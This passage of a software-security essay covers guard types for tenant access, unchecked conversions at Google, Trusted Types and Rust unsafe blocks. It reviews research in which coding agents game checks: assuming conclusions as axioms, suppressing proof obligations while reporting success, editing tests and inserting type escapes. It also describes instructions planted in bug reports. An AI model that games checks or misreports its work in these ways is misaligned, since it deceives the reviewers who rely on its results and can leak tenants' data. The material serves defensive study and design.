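An attacker may also have planted an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a bug report or the documentation of a third-party library. For example, the attacker might write that a certain handler is for internal use and doesn't need a membership check. Comments and permission to stop won't reliably help, because the attacker can rewrite the instruction until it works. The most dependable defence is to keep the raw constructor out of the agent's reach, as Odersky and colleagues did for secrets in their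 Scala experiments.

A reviewer who sees only the finished line of code can't tell these cases apart. The agent's session log may help, because it records which attempts failed and what the agent read beforehand. Most of the evidence is about agents under pressure to pass a check.

### Assumption commands in proof tools

Proof tools let users assert a statement without proving it. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and `axiom` declares a statement to be true. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, both have an `assume` command, which makes the tool accept a condition at one point in a program. These commands have legitimate uses, such as marking unfinished work or stating a fact about hardware that the tool can't examine. But if an agent uses one for the statement it was supposed to prove, that is equivalent to passing `true` to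 `NewTenantAccess`.

*TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that Verus still reports zero errors when a proof merely assumes that the program is correct. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls added assumptions a common pattern of cheating. In its example, a model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The function's loop looks right, but the model assumed the whole conclusion instead of proving it. Similarly, a handler with `true` works correctly for every user who is a member.

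#### When models add axioms

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested how readily models take this route. They used 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then try to prove the theorem. Each model attempted every problem three times under each set of instructions.

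When the models wrote everything in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In some runs they told the model which answer to prove, even if it was wrong. The models reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of these runs, depending on the model, the problem set and the instructions. They still mostly reported failure when the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Across all the one-pass runs, 124 proofs led to a wrong answer, and a language model acting as judge rated the translations behind 95 of these as faithful. The judge was imperfect, though, and missed a case where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

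The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (about 12 per cent). Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. The additions tended to follow failed attempts. On problems where GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 proof attempts in the runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in the rest. In at least one case GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, completed the proof and then answered "uncertain" because it recognised that the axiom was illegitimate.

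DeepSeek-R1 changed the fixed statements in only two cases. It made its mistakes earlier, when it translated the premises. These mistakes are harder to detect because the proof is then consistent with the axioms.

The two-stage version is closer to a guard type because the agent has to supply evidence for a statement that is already fixed. GPT-5 respected the restriction in most runs and tended to break it when it got stuck. But the tasks were short logic puzzles and the models date from 2025, so the 12 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for request handlers.

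#### Whole repositories in Lean

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a much larger task in *Vero*. They converted 43 real software projects into Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications, which are precise statements of what the code must do. In one mode the agents had to prove that existing code met the specifications, and in the other they also had to write the code. GPT-5.5 ran at two levels of reasoning effort in the Codex agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code. Each run had a 90-minute limit.

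After each run, a grader listed the axioms each theorem depended on and accepted only Lean's three standard ones. It rejected 368 results for using others. If that total covers all eight combinations of agent and mode, it is about 1.7 per cent of the results.

Most of the 368 were less serious than a literal `true`. The usual cause was `native_decide`, a Lean command that proves a statement by running compiled code instead of having Lean's small trusted kernel check each step. GPT-5.5 used it for 28 of the 53 specifications in one project. Ye and colleagues show one of these statements, noting that it is true and that the command is legitimate Lean. The agent had relied on more unchecked machinery than the benchmark allowed, but it hadn't just asserted the answer.

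A more serious case came up during the benchmark's development. An agent had to write a function that finds shortest paths and prove it correct. For the proof, the agent defined the function as whatever answer the specification required, then attached a separate algorithm for the program to run. The proof was therefore true by definition and showed nothing about the algorithm. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed this, because the algorithm gave the same output as the reference code on 20,440 test graphs. The grader now rejects the Lean feature that made the substitution possible.

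The agents also differed in how they failed. At its higher effort setting, GPT-5.5 attempted most of the hard specifications, and the grader rejected 14 per cent of those it left unsolved as cheating. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write both code and proofs, it left 1,095 specifications unsolved, of which it never attempted 1,074. The grader rejected the other 21 for their axioms. Ye and colleagues attribute this pattern to speed, because Opus wrote most of its proof text in the last half hour. Its few rejections therefore may not show restraint, since an agent that runs out of time before it gets stuck has little reason to take a shortcut.

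#### How benchmarks detect assumptions

The simplest check compares the text of the task with the text of the answer. *TLA-Verus* rejects any assumption marker that appears in the answer but not in the task, and *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* compares assumption keywords in the same way. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which covers Dafny, Verus and Lean, searches for known bypass patterns before it runs the proof checker. Ye and colleagues combine the list of axioms with a screen that uses fixed rules and a language model judge to find suspicious new definitions.

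| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare keywords in task and answer | New assumption commands | A bypass that uses no listed keyword |
| List the axioms behind each theorem | `sorry` and added axioms, even in a distant file | A definition that makes the theorem trivial |
| Screen new definitions | Definitions that ignore their inputs or override standard ones | Patterns outside the rules, and mistakes by the judge |
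| Run hidden tests | Wrong output | A correct program with an empty proof |

Go has no counterpart to Lean's list of axioms, so its compiler can't report which exports depend on a `TenantAccess` that came from a literal `true`. But a gate can imitate the keyword comparison by rejecting any change that adds a call to the raw constructor.

#### Proofs that establish very little

An agent can also produce an empty guarantee without using an assumption command. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny solutions to the short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition (a condition that a function's result must satisfy), so Dafny had checked little beyond properties such as whether the program always finishes. Only 1.9 per cent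 had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function in a separate specification.

The model was following an example in its prompt, not cheating. Vempaty and colleagues had reproduced an earlier system whose prompt contains an example without postconditions. They also caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so the 1.9 per cent figure doesn't mean that all the other programs were unchecked. The result suggests that an agent working with guard types may copy an unverified call from existing code just as readily.

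A reference to the specification doesn't guarantee much if the specification is weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect` that accepts any non-negative result, so Dafny verifies a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Like `isMember`, the name implies a stronger check than the code performs. Their own system requires every program to refer to its specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks.

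### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a larger project outside a benchmark. Coding agents wrote cryptography, secure network protocols and a chat client in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal proof. The agents were GPT-5.5 in Codex and later Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The tool GNATprove turned the code and its stated conditions into proof obligations, small statements that must all hold, and proved them automatically where it could. A human supervisor chose the overall direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

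GNATprove discharged 49,280 obligations. Of these, 5,039 belong to a data structure that a person wrote, and the other 44,241 to the agents' own code. For a few basic components, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For the network protocols and the newer encryption schemes, they show only that the program won't fail from errors such as arithmetic overflow or reading outside an array.

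#### Were assumptions allowed?

In the first version of one encryption scheme, the agent couldn't prove some of the obligations, so it suppressed them with SPARK's assumption command, `pragma Assume`, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp then added a rule to the agents' instruction file. The rule forbids using the command to hide obligations that fail because of weak code or weak conditions, but doesn't ban it entirely.

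That stopped this evasion, but the agent then began a similar one, excluding code from the proof with a setting that makes GNATprove skip it. The project needs this setting in some places, such as for network sockets, which SPARK can't model, so Philipp decided against an automatic ban. Only the written instructions and human review limit its use. Philipp reports that the finished collection assumes no mathematical axioms, but the proofs still rely on the stated behaviour of the excluded code.

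The agents didn't always evade hard proofs. When two obligations were too difficult for the automatic solvers, an agent proved them in Isabelle, an interactive proof assistant. It had instructions for using this stronger tool and could use the tool's feedback to make progress.

#### What the prover missed

The clearest failure was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing several fields in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove discharged every proof obligation because nobody had stated the correct order as a condition. The initial handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work because that step doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed.

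For an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoder that always packed two bits into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

Proofs of correct output also can't show whether a program leaks secrets through its running time. Philipp added separate timing tools to the loop as a gate. These tools can find such leaks but can't prove there are none.

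A missing tenant condition in `CheckTenantAccess` would be the same kind of error as the one in the FrodoKEM encoder, since tests with a single tenant wouldn't reveal it. The project confirms the assumption that a capable agent may use an unverified route in real work and find another after a rule closes the first. Philipp doesn't say how many attempts there were and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the report how common this is.

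### Type escapes in TypeScript pull requests

TypeScript has more everyday ways to get around a type error. If a programmer gives a value the type `any`, the compiler stops checking how the program uses it. A type assertion makes the compiler treat a value as having whatever type the programmer chooses, and a non-null assertion makes it treat a value as present. All three let client code get past an error without fixing its cause, and `any` and type assertions also let it produce a guard value without calling a constructor.

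Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared how AI agents and people used these features in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. They started with about 38,700 TypeScript pull requests and used text patterns and then two language models to select those that dealt with types. This left 545 by AI agents and 269 by people. The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, in the versions in use by October 2025.

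The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, compared with 0.24 for human developers. The agents also used more type assertions and non-null assertions. But Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about two and a half times for each removal.

Agents and people differ less clearly than the ninefold difference in averages suggests. Lee and colleagues report a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about six additions per pull request, so some pull requests must have added many while most added few or none. The averages also aren't adjusted for how much code each pull request contained, and agents and people may have worked on different tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. The counts are consistent with that conclusion but don't show why an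 agent chose `any`.

*AIRA* (2026), an audit of risky patterns in AI-generated code, shows how a single file can skew such a comparison. In its TypeScript sample, human files averaged 0.32 serious findings each, and agent files averaged 0.15. But one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 human findings, and without it the human average fell to about 0.10. The audit didn't cover type escapes, but a few unusual files could distort a count of `any` in the same way.

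Project maintainers accepted 45.8 per cent of the agents' type-related pull requests and 25.3 per cent of the human ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that reviewers may let type problems through more easily in some contexts. But maintainers rejected 42.6 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 2.6 per cent of the human ones. The two acceptance rates are hard to compare because about 72 per cent of the human pull requests had been neither accepted nor rejected.

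An agent can also use an escape openly and with approval. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add type information to old JavaScript projects and aren't supposed to change how the programs behave. If an agent can't fix an error within that limit, it inserts a comment that suppresses the error. It marks likely bugs for a person to review and gives a neutral explanation for code that works but doesn't fit the type system. After every edit, an automatic check compares the new JavaScript with the original.

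### Passing tests without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take a shortcut when they cannot pass the tests honestly. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. The prompt tells agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any agent that passes has disobeyed the prompt.

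GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, whose projects have many files, and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods.

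Zhong and colleagues then changed the agents' working conditions:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% |

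The strict prompt was much less effective for o3, which still took shortcuts on a third of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Letting Claude Opus 4.1 ask for a human made little difference. Making the tests read-only prevented edits to them but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary, possible tasks.

These models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The tasks are also harder than obtaining a missing `TenantAccess`, because an agent can usually write a membership query. The closest equivalent would be writing a handler in a part of the program that can't access the membership records. Still, the results suggest that teams should give agents an explicit way to report that they can't establish a fact, as *AgenticTyper* does for type errors.

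*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classifies the ways agents pass benchmark tasks without solving them. Its categories include fixed outputs for known test inputs, weakened tests, and claims of success that omit a failure the agent saw. Another category covers an agent that picks "a weaker evaluation path that the environment exposed as an affordance". An open `NewTenantAccess` next to a verified `CheckTenantAccess` fits that description well.

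Training may contribute to the habit. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to exploit the test system instead of writing the intended code. Rewarding code that compiles could similarly lead a model to bypass type errors instead of fixing them, though none of these experiments tested that.

### An experiment with guard constructors

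To measure the risk directly, researchers could build a small invoice service in Go with several tenants and ask agents to add handlers to it. They would compare versions of the service and of the task:

| Version | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Only the raw constructor is available | How often agents write a correct membership query themselves |
| Raw and verified constructors are both available | Which one agents choose |
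| Only the verified constructor is available | Whether agents still finish the task, and whether they try an escape hatch |
| The raw constructor has a comment explaining `isMember` | How many unverified calls come from ignorance |
| The first membership query fails a gate for an unrelated reason | How many come from pressure |
| No membership records are within reach | Whether agents stop and report the problem |
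| A bug report contains a planted instruction | Whether an attacker can trigger an unverified call |

After each run, a hidden test would sign in as a user from another tenant and request an invoice through the new handler. If the handler returned the invoice, the run would count as a breach. The researchers would also need to inspect every new place where the code constructs the guard type, because a handler that hard-codes `true` can pass the hidden test if it checks membership elsewhere, and one that runs a query can fail if the query is wrong. The agent's final report also matters because an unverified call that the agent points out is easier to fix than one it hides.

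The rates may be low, so the experiment would have to be fairly large. If agents made unverified calls in 5 per cent of tasks in one version and 1 per cent in another, the researchers would need about 280 tasks per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they saw no breaches in 300 independent tasks, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 1 per cent. They would need many different tasks, because an agent may make the same choice each time it repeats one. They would also have to test several models and repeat the experiment as new ones appear, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 responded so differently to the option of asking for a human.

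## Naming and reviewing every unverified construction site

Some code has to turn an outside fact into a guard value. For example, `CheckTenantAccess` queries for a row and then calls a raw constructor, which does no checking of its own. A team can't eliminate these constructor calls, but it can make them easy to find and keep them few enough to review.

singron's team did this by calling the raw constructor `TenantAccess.newUnverified` and heavily scrutinising its callers, which were typically just login-token parsers and specific database lookups. Everywhere else, code could use the user and tenant inside a `TenantAccess` without further scrutiny. In Go, with the inputs of Brooks's constructor, the equivalent might be:

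```go
// NewUnverifiedTenantAccess does not look up the membership.
// The caller must have established that principal belongs to tenant.
func NewUnverifiedTenantAccess(principal AuthenticatedUser,
    tenant TenantID, isMember bool) (TenantAccess, error)
```

"Unverified" describes the constructor, not the value. When `CheckTenantAccess` passes its query result to the constructor, the `TenantAccess` it gets back is as reliable as the query.

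A text search for `NewUnverifiedTenantAccess` finds every use, and a reviewer is likely to notice "Unverified" in a long list of changes. The name also helps an agent that would otherwise act out of ignorance, but it does much less to stop one under pressure to pass a gate. The compiler treats the constructor like any other function. *Names are not type safety* warns maintainers of a trusted module against adding "unsafe trapdoors", and this constructor is one. In singron's practice, the safety comes from reviewing the callers. If forty calls build up without review, the next agent will probably take them as the normal way to get a `TenantAccess`.

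### Unchecked conversions at Google

Google has used the same arrangement for over a decade against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's text runs as code in a victim's browser. Christoph Kern's *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014) explains the problem with an imaginary photo-sharing site. One user names an album, and the site inserts that name into a notice for another user. If the name contains HTML with a script in it, the second user's browser runs the script with that user's privileges.

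The usual defence was to teach programmers to neutralise such text and to have reviewers trace it through the program. A large application has hundreds or thousands of these flows, and any of them can contain a mistake. Kern, who works on security at Google, found that training and review reduced the number of bugs but couldn't give much confidence that none remained.

Google therefore introduced guard types such as `SafeHtml`, for markup that won't run an attacker's script. Functions that insert HTML into a page accept only this type. In general, the text alone isn't enough to determine whether it qualifies, because that may depend on where the text came from. Most `SafeHtml` values come from templates that neutralise inserted text automatically. The rest come from an unchecked conversion, a function that returns any string as `SafeHtml` without inspecting it. Kern requires a security review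 of every use to establish that the string meets the type's conditions in every possible program state.

In the photo-sharing example, users can format their profile text with fonts and links, so the site can't treat it as plain text. A sanitizer removes any markup that could run a script, and the unchecked conversion is in the same package. Reviewers can read and test that package on its own. Other code calls the sanitizer and never uses the conversion directly, just as handlers call `CheckTenantAccess`.

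Before the repair, the server trusted the formatting editor in the user's browser to send only harmless markup, but an attacker could alter the editor and send anything. Kern suggests that such a bug could arise when front-end and back-end developers misunderstand who is responsible for the check. Passing `true` in a handler because "the login layer has surely dealt with that" is the same kind of mistake.

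#### When a constant is good evidence

Databases have a related problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a query and changes its meaning. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, describes a guard type called `TrustedSqlString` for queries made up only of text that the developers control. In Go, a package can come close to enforcing this with a private type:

```go
type constantText string

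func NewQuery(text constantText) TrustedSqlString
```

Go converts a string literal to `constantText` automatically, so `NewQuery("SELECT ...")` compiles. It doesn't convert a string variable, and code in other packages can't convert one explicitly because the type is private. Callers therefore have to pass user input separately, as a query parameter.

Here the constructor should take a constant, because the claim is about who wrote the text. With `isMember`, the claim is about a row in a database, which the programmer couldn't have known when writing the code. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a constant is supposed to prove before judging it.

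### Published figures on exceptions and defects

Google made its compile-time checks mandatory for all its JavaScript in early 2018. The security team exempted existing violations automatically so that old code would still compile, and required an expert's approval for new ones. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1 per cent of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption.

From October 2018 to February 2019, the experts received fewer than eight review requests a week on average, even though the company had tens of thousands of web developers. They approved some as they stood, sent some back for changes, and rejected others because an existing safe function would work. In later years, fewer than 0.1 per cent of JavaScript changes went through such a review. According to Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), a small team maintains the safe libraries and checks and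 supports the many thousands of developers who use them.

Google has published before-and-after counts for three applications:

| Application | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A large application with over 1,000 templates | 31 XSS bugs in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
| A second large application, still migrating | 21 in 2012 | 9 in the year to mid-2014 |
| One product, counting only XSS in browser-side code | 10 in the year before adoption | 1 in the year after |

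Kern calls the 2014 counts anecdotal, since developer education and the size of the code also affect them. The later figures are consistent with those counts. Large applications such as Gmail once had tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year each. In 2024 Kern put the residual number in the low single digits across all applications built on the hardened frameworks, and in 2025 gave an average of less than one report a year across hundreds of them. The applications with typed database queries had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade.

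These numbers all measure the approach as a whole, including the automatic templates and the ban on dangerous functions, so they don't isolate the effect of the reviews. They also count only bugs that somebody found. As XSS in browser-side code became a smaller share of serious reports, a growing proportion of it came from old, exempted code, even though the number of exempted files was falling. This is a reason for a team with guard types to look first at the exceptions it granted when it introduced the types.

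### Policies in the browser

A compiler can check only the code it compiles, and web pages often load scripts from elsewhere. W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024), a draft web standard, moves the check into the browser. Protected functions accept typed values in place of strings, and only policies that the application defines can create those values. A policy is a named object with conversion functions:

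```js
const policy = trustedTypes.createPolicy("profile-html", {
  createHTML: (input) => DOMPurify.sanitize(input),
});
element.innerHTML = policy.createHTML(aboutText);
```

DOMPurify is a widely used sanitizer, and `innerHTML` is the property through which a script inserts markup into a page. The site turns on enforcement in a header that it sends with the page:

```text
Content-Security-Policy: require-trusted-types-for 'script'; trusted-types profile-html
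```

The first instruction makes the browser raise an error if a script assigns a plain string to `innerHTML`. The second lists the policies that scripts may create, as MDN's *Trusted Types API* explains. Once enforcement is on, only the code inside a policy can introduce DOM-based XSS, according to web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types*. W3C expects this small, isolated code to be much easier to review and monitor than the whole application.

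The header restricts the names of policies but not what they do. Website Spec, a guide for site owners, lists a default policy that returns its input unchanged as a common mistake. The type check passes, and the attacker's text goes into the page unchanged. This is like passing `true` to `NewTenantAccess`, but it is harder to review because the browser applies the policy named `default` to any string that reaches a protected function, without a call that a reviewer could find. The default policy is meant for third-party code that the site can't change, and it is useful if it sanitizes its input. If it doesn't, every assignment to `innerHTML` becomes an unverified construction site.

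Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021) reports that Google had deployed Trusted Types in over 130 services since 2019 and had seen no browser-side XSS in them. Kotowicz's *Trusted Types* (2021) presents it as a complement to static analysis because it gives guarantees at runtime. He told PortSwigger, in *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019*, that the biggest practical benefit was steering developers away from risky patterns.

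### Unsafe blocks in Rust and TCB names in LIO

Rust builds the naming into the language. Its standard library has a function `from_utf8`, which checks that some bytes are valid text, and a faster `from_utf8_unchecked`, which doesn't. The second is an `unsafe` function, so the compiler accepts a call only inside an `unsafe` block. By convention, the function's documentation states what the caller must guarantee, and a comment above the block explains why the guarantee holds:

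```rust
// SAFETY: bytes contains only ASCII digits, because the loop
// above returned an error for anything else.
let text = unsafe { std::str::from_utf8_unchecked(&bytes) };
```

Clippy, Rust's standard linter, can reject an `unsafe` block that lacks a comment explaining why it is safe. It can't check whether the explanation is true, but a reviewer can work faster by testing a specific claim than by guessing the author's reasoning. Rust programmers normally reserve `unsafe` for operations that could corrupt memory, so a constructor for tenant access should use the same kind of comment but not the `unsafe` keyword.

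Kern wants reviewers to consider the whole module, not just the `unsafe` block. His example is a simplified array type with a private pointer and a private length. The method that reads an element compares the position with the length and then reads memory in an `unsafe` block. This is correct only while the stored length is correct. Another method in the same module could set the length to a million without using `unsafe`, and the unedited block would then read memory outside the array. The guard package in Go has the same weakness, since a function inside it could change the `tenant` field of an existing `TenantAccess` without appearing in any list of constructor calls.

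As evidence on defects, Kern cites Android, where the share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 after the team began to favour memory-safe languages, including Rust, for new code. The drop reflects the change of languages and doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing `unsafe` blocks.

LIO, a Haskell library that controls where a program may send confidential data, combines a warning in the name with a compiler check. Functions and constructors that could break its guarantees have names ending in `TCB`, for trusted computing base, a security term for the code that has to be correct. For example, `LabeledTCB` attaches a confidentiality label to data without any check. The module that exports these names is marked `Unsafe`, so the compiler won't let a module in Safe Haskell's `Safe` mode import it. Trusted modules can still import it, and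 the suffix shows readers where they use these functions and constructors.

A team can combine singron's and Brooks's approaches. In Go, it can put `NewUnverifiedTenantAccess` in the `internal` directory, where handlers can't import it, and keep the name for the few files that can.

### Reviewing three sites

A review of a guard type can follow five steps:

1. List every place that mentions the raw constructor, including places that store it in a variable or pass it to another function.
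2. State the relationship that each site claims, in a sentence about the actual arguments.
3. Trace every argument back to its source.
4. Check what happens on each failure path, such as a query that times out.
5. Record the reason for accepting the site next to the call.

The list in the first step has to include calls to functions that wrap an unverified constructor. Kern describes a similar case, a function `getWidgetsBy` that inserts its argument into a database query. Every call to it is as risky as a direct call to the query function. Likewise, a helper that passes its inputs to `NewUnverifiedTenantAccess` without verifying anything is an unverified constructor. Its name should include "Unverified", and its callers belong on the list.

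For the third step, *Securing the Tangled Web* describes how reviewers trace a string backwards until they can show that the application controls it, that code along the way made it safe, or that neither is true. The trace continues past the database, because the album title in Kern's example comes from the site's own storage but was typed in earlier by another user. Memberships need a stricter rule than strings, because the application fully controls a literal `true`, but that value isn't evidence of membership.

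Suppose the list for `TenantAccess` has three entries, all inside the trusted package `access`:

```go
// Site 1: an ordinary request
func (m *Memberships) CheckTenantAccess(ctx context.Context,
    principal AuthenticatedUser, tenant TenantID) (TenantAccess, error) {
    found, err := m.contains(ctx, principal, tenant)
    if err != nil {
        return TenantAccess{}, err
    }
    return guards.NewUnverifiedTenantAccess(principal, tenant, found)
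}

// Site 2: an export that runs overnight
func (j *Jobs) Resume(ctx context.Context, id JobID) (TenantAccess, error) {
    job, err := j.load(ctx, id)
    if err != nil {
        return TenantAccess{}, err
    }
    found, err := j.members.contains(ctx, job.User, job.Tenant)
    if err != nil {
        found = job.WasMember // database busy, use the stored answer
    }
    return guards.NewUnverifiedTenantAccess(job.User, job.Tenant, found)
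}

// Site 3: the support page
func OpenForSupport(employee AuthenticatedUser,
    tenant TenantID) (TenantAccess, error) {
    return guards.NewUnverifiedTenantAccess(employee, tenant, true)
}
```

The review gives these results:

| Question | `CheckTenantAccess` | `Resume` | `OpenForSupport` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the site claim? | The principal belongs to the tenant | The user who queued the job still belongs to the tenant | The support employee belongs to the customer's tenant |
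| Where does the user come from? | The login step | The job record | The login step |
| Where does the tenant come from? | The request | The job record | The request |
| Where does `isMember` come from? | A query about the same user and tenant | The same query, or an old answer | A constant |
| What happens if the lookup fails? | The function returns an error | The job continues with the old answer | There is no lookup |
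| Decision | Accept | Return for changes | Reject |

`CheckTenantAccess` passes because the query and the constructor use the same user and tenant, but the reviewer still has to read `contains` to confirm that its SQL has the tenant condition.

`Resume` behaves correctly in a test with a working database, but its branch for a failed query is wrong. If the query fails at night because the database is busy, the job uses the answer from the afternoon, so Alice gets her export even if an administrator has since removed her from Acme. An agent could easily add this branch to stop a job from failing. The fix is to return the error and let the queue retry later.

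The trace reveals a second problem with `Resume`, because the user comes from a job record. Any handler that can write to the jobs table can insert a record with user 17's number. The query then confirms that user 17 belongs to the tenant, and the export may go to whoever inserted the record. Only the trusted module should be able to write to that table. `load` also has to rebuild an `AuthenticatedUser` from a stored number, so it is a construction site for that type and needs its own entry on the type's list.

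The second step is enough to find the fault at the support page. Support employees don't belong to customers' tenants, so the claim is false whenever the page works as intended. The reason to let them in is probably the customer's open support ticket. That is a different relationship and should have its own guard type, `SupportAccess`, with a constructor that looks up the ticket. Functions that only read invoices could accept `SupportAccess`, while functions that approve payments could still require `TenantAccess`.

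A constant isn't always wrong, though. If `CheckTenantAccess` returned early whenever `found` was false and then passed `true`, it would be just as sound as before. A rule that bans the literal would reject this version and accept `user.IsActive()`. Reviewers can use such a rule to decide where to look first, but they still have to read the path that leads to the call.

The record for the first site could look like this:

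```go
// UNVERIFIED: principal is a member of tenant.
// Reason: found comes from contains, called above with the same
// principal and tenant. A failed query returns before this line.
// Depends on: contains and its SQL.
```

The last line is for whoever later edits the query. That edit can make the reason false without changing the constructor call, so the call has to be reviewed again.

### Enforcing the list

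A list that people maintain from memory soon goes out of date. Kern wrote in 2014 that even moderate-sized projects need automatic enforcement, because otherwise violations "are bound to creep in". At the time, Google's build system controlled which packages could use an unchecked conversion. In *Safe Coding*, Kern recommends a central allowlist managed by a team of experts, but says a simple text search before each change goes in can be enough for a smaller codebase.

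For the Go service, such a gate needs two commands:

```sh
git grep --untracked -c 'NewUnverified' -- '*.go' \
    ':!access/internal/guards' | sort > found-sites.txt
diff allowed-sites.txt found-sites.txt
```

The first command counts the lines that mention raw constructors in each file outside the package that defines them. `--untracked` includes new files that the agent hasn't yet added to version control. The second command fails if the counts differ from the approved list, even if the only change is a removed site. The team then has to lower the approved number, so nobody can later add a new call under the old count.

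The count doesn't change if an agent replaces a sound call with an unsound one in the same file, but a required reviewer can catch the change. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file assigns parts of a project to particular people, and a repository setting blocks any change to those parts until one of them approves it. The file should assign reviewers to the whole `access` directory, including the queries, and to the approved list, since an agent that can edit the list can approve its own call.

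A lint rule can be more precise than a text search because it works on the program's structure and types. Error Prone, a checker for Java that Google publishes, can restrict a method to approved callers. In Go, the linter forbidigo can ban a function by name. Kern says that the message from such a check should direct developers to the safe alternative, because they then get the advice when they need it. For a coding agent the message is also an instruction, so its wording deserves some care:

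```text
NewUnverifiedTenantAccess may be used only at reviewed sites.
Call access.CheckTenantAccess instead. If it does not fit your case,
stop and describe what you need. Do not add a new site.
```

The offer to stop is there because Zhong and colleagues found that some models took far fewer shortcuts when they could ask for a human.

### The arithmetic of 200 checks and three

If the 200 handlers each check membership separately, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 87 per cent. If three reviewed sites create all the guard values, each with the same 1 per cent chance, it falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. This calculation assumes that review does not lower the error rate at each site, so the whole difference comes from having fewer places to go wrong. Each of the three sites would need an almost 50 per cent chance of error to bring the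 total back to 87 per cent.

But an error at one of the three sites does more damage. By the soundness condition, if even one site is wrong, no function can rely on a `TenantAccess` by its type alone. If each of the 200 handlers gets its value from one of the three sites, the expected number of handlers with a faulty check is still 200 × 0.01 = 2. However, separate checks usually leave a couple of handlers wrong, while sharing three sites usually leaves none wrong but occasionally makes a large part of the service wrong at once.

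Centralising the checks therefore lowers the expected damage only if the team then improves each check. If the team moves its checks into three functions and doesn't read them, leaks mostly become rarer but larger. Thirty hours of review allows nine minutes for each of 200 handlers, or ten hours for each of the three functions. If the longer review catches nine out of ten errors, the expected number of faulty handlers falls from 2 to 0.2.

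### When agents add sites faster than people review them

Google's experts could keep up because developers rarely needed an exception and sent fewer than eight requests a week. Agents may need exceptions no more often per change than people do, but they can make many more changes and so send many more requests. Suppose a team can properly review eight sites a week, and its agents produce 500 changes a week, of which 5 per cent add a site. The team then gets 25 new sites a week, so its backlog grows by 17 a week and passes 200 after twelve weeks. The reviewers will then either delay a lot of work or start to skim, which may be no safer than skipping the review.

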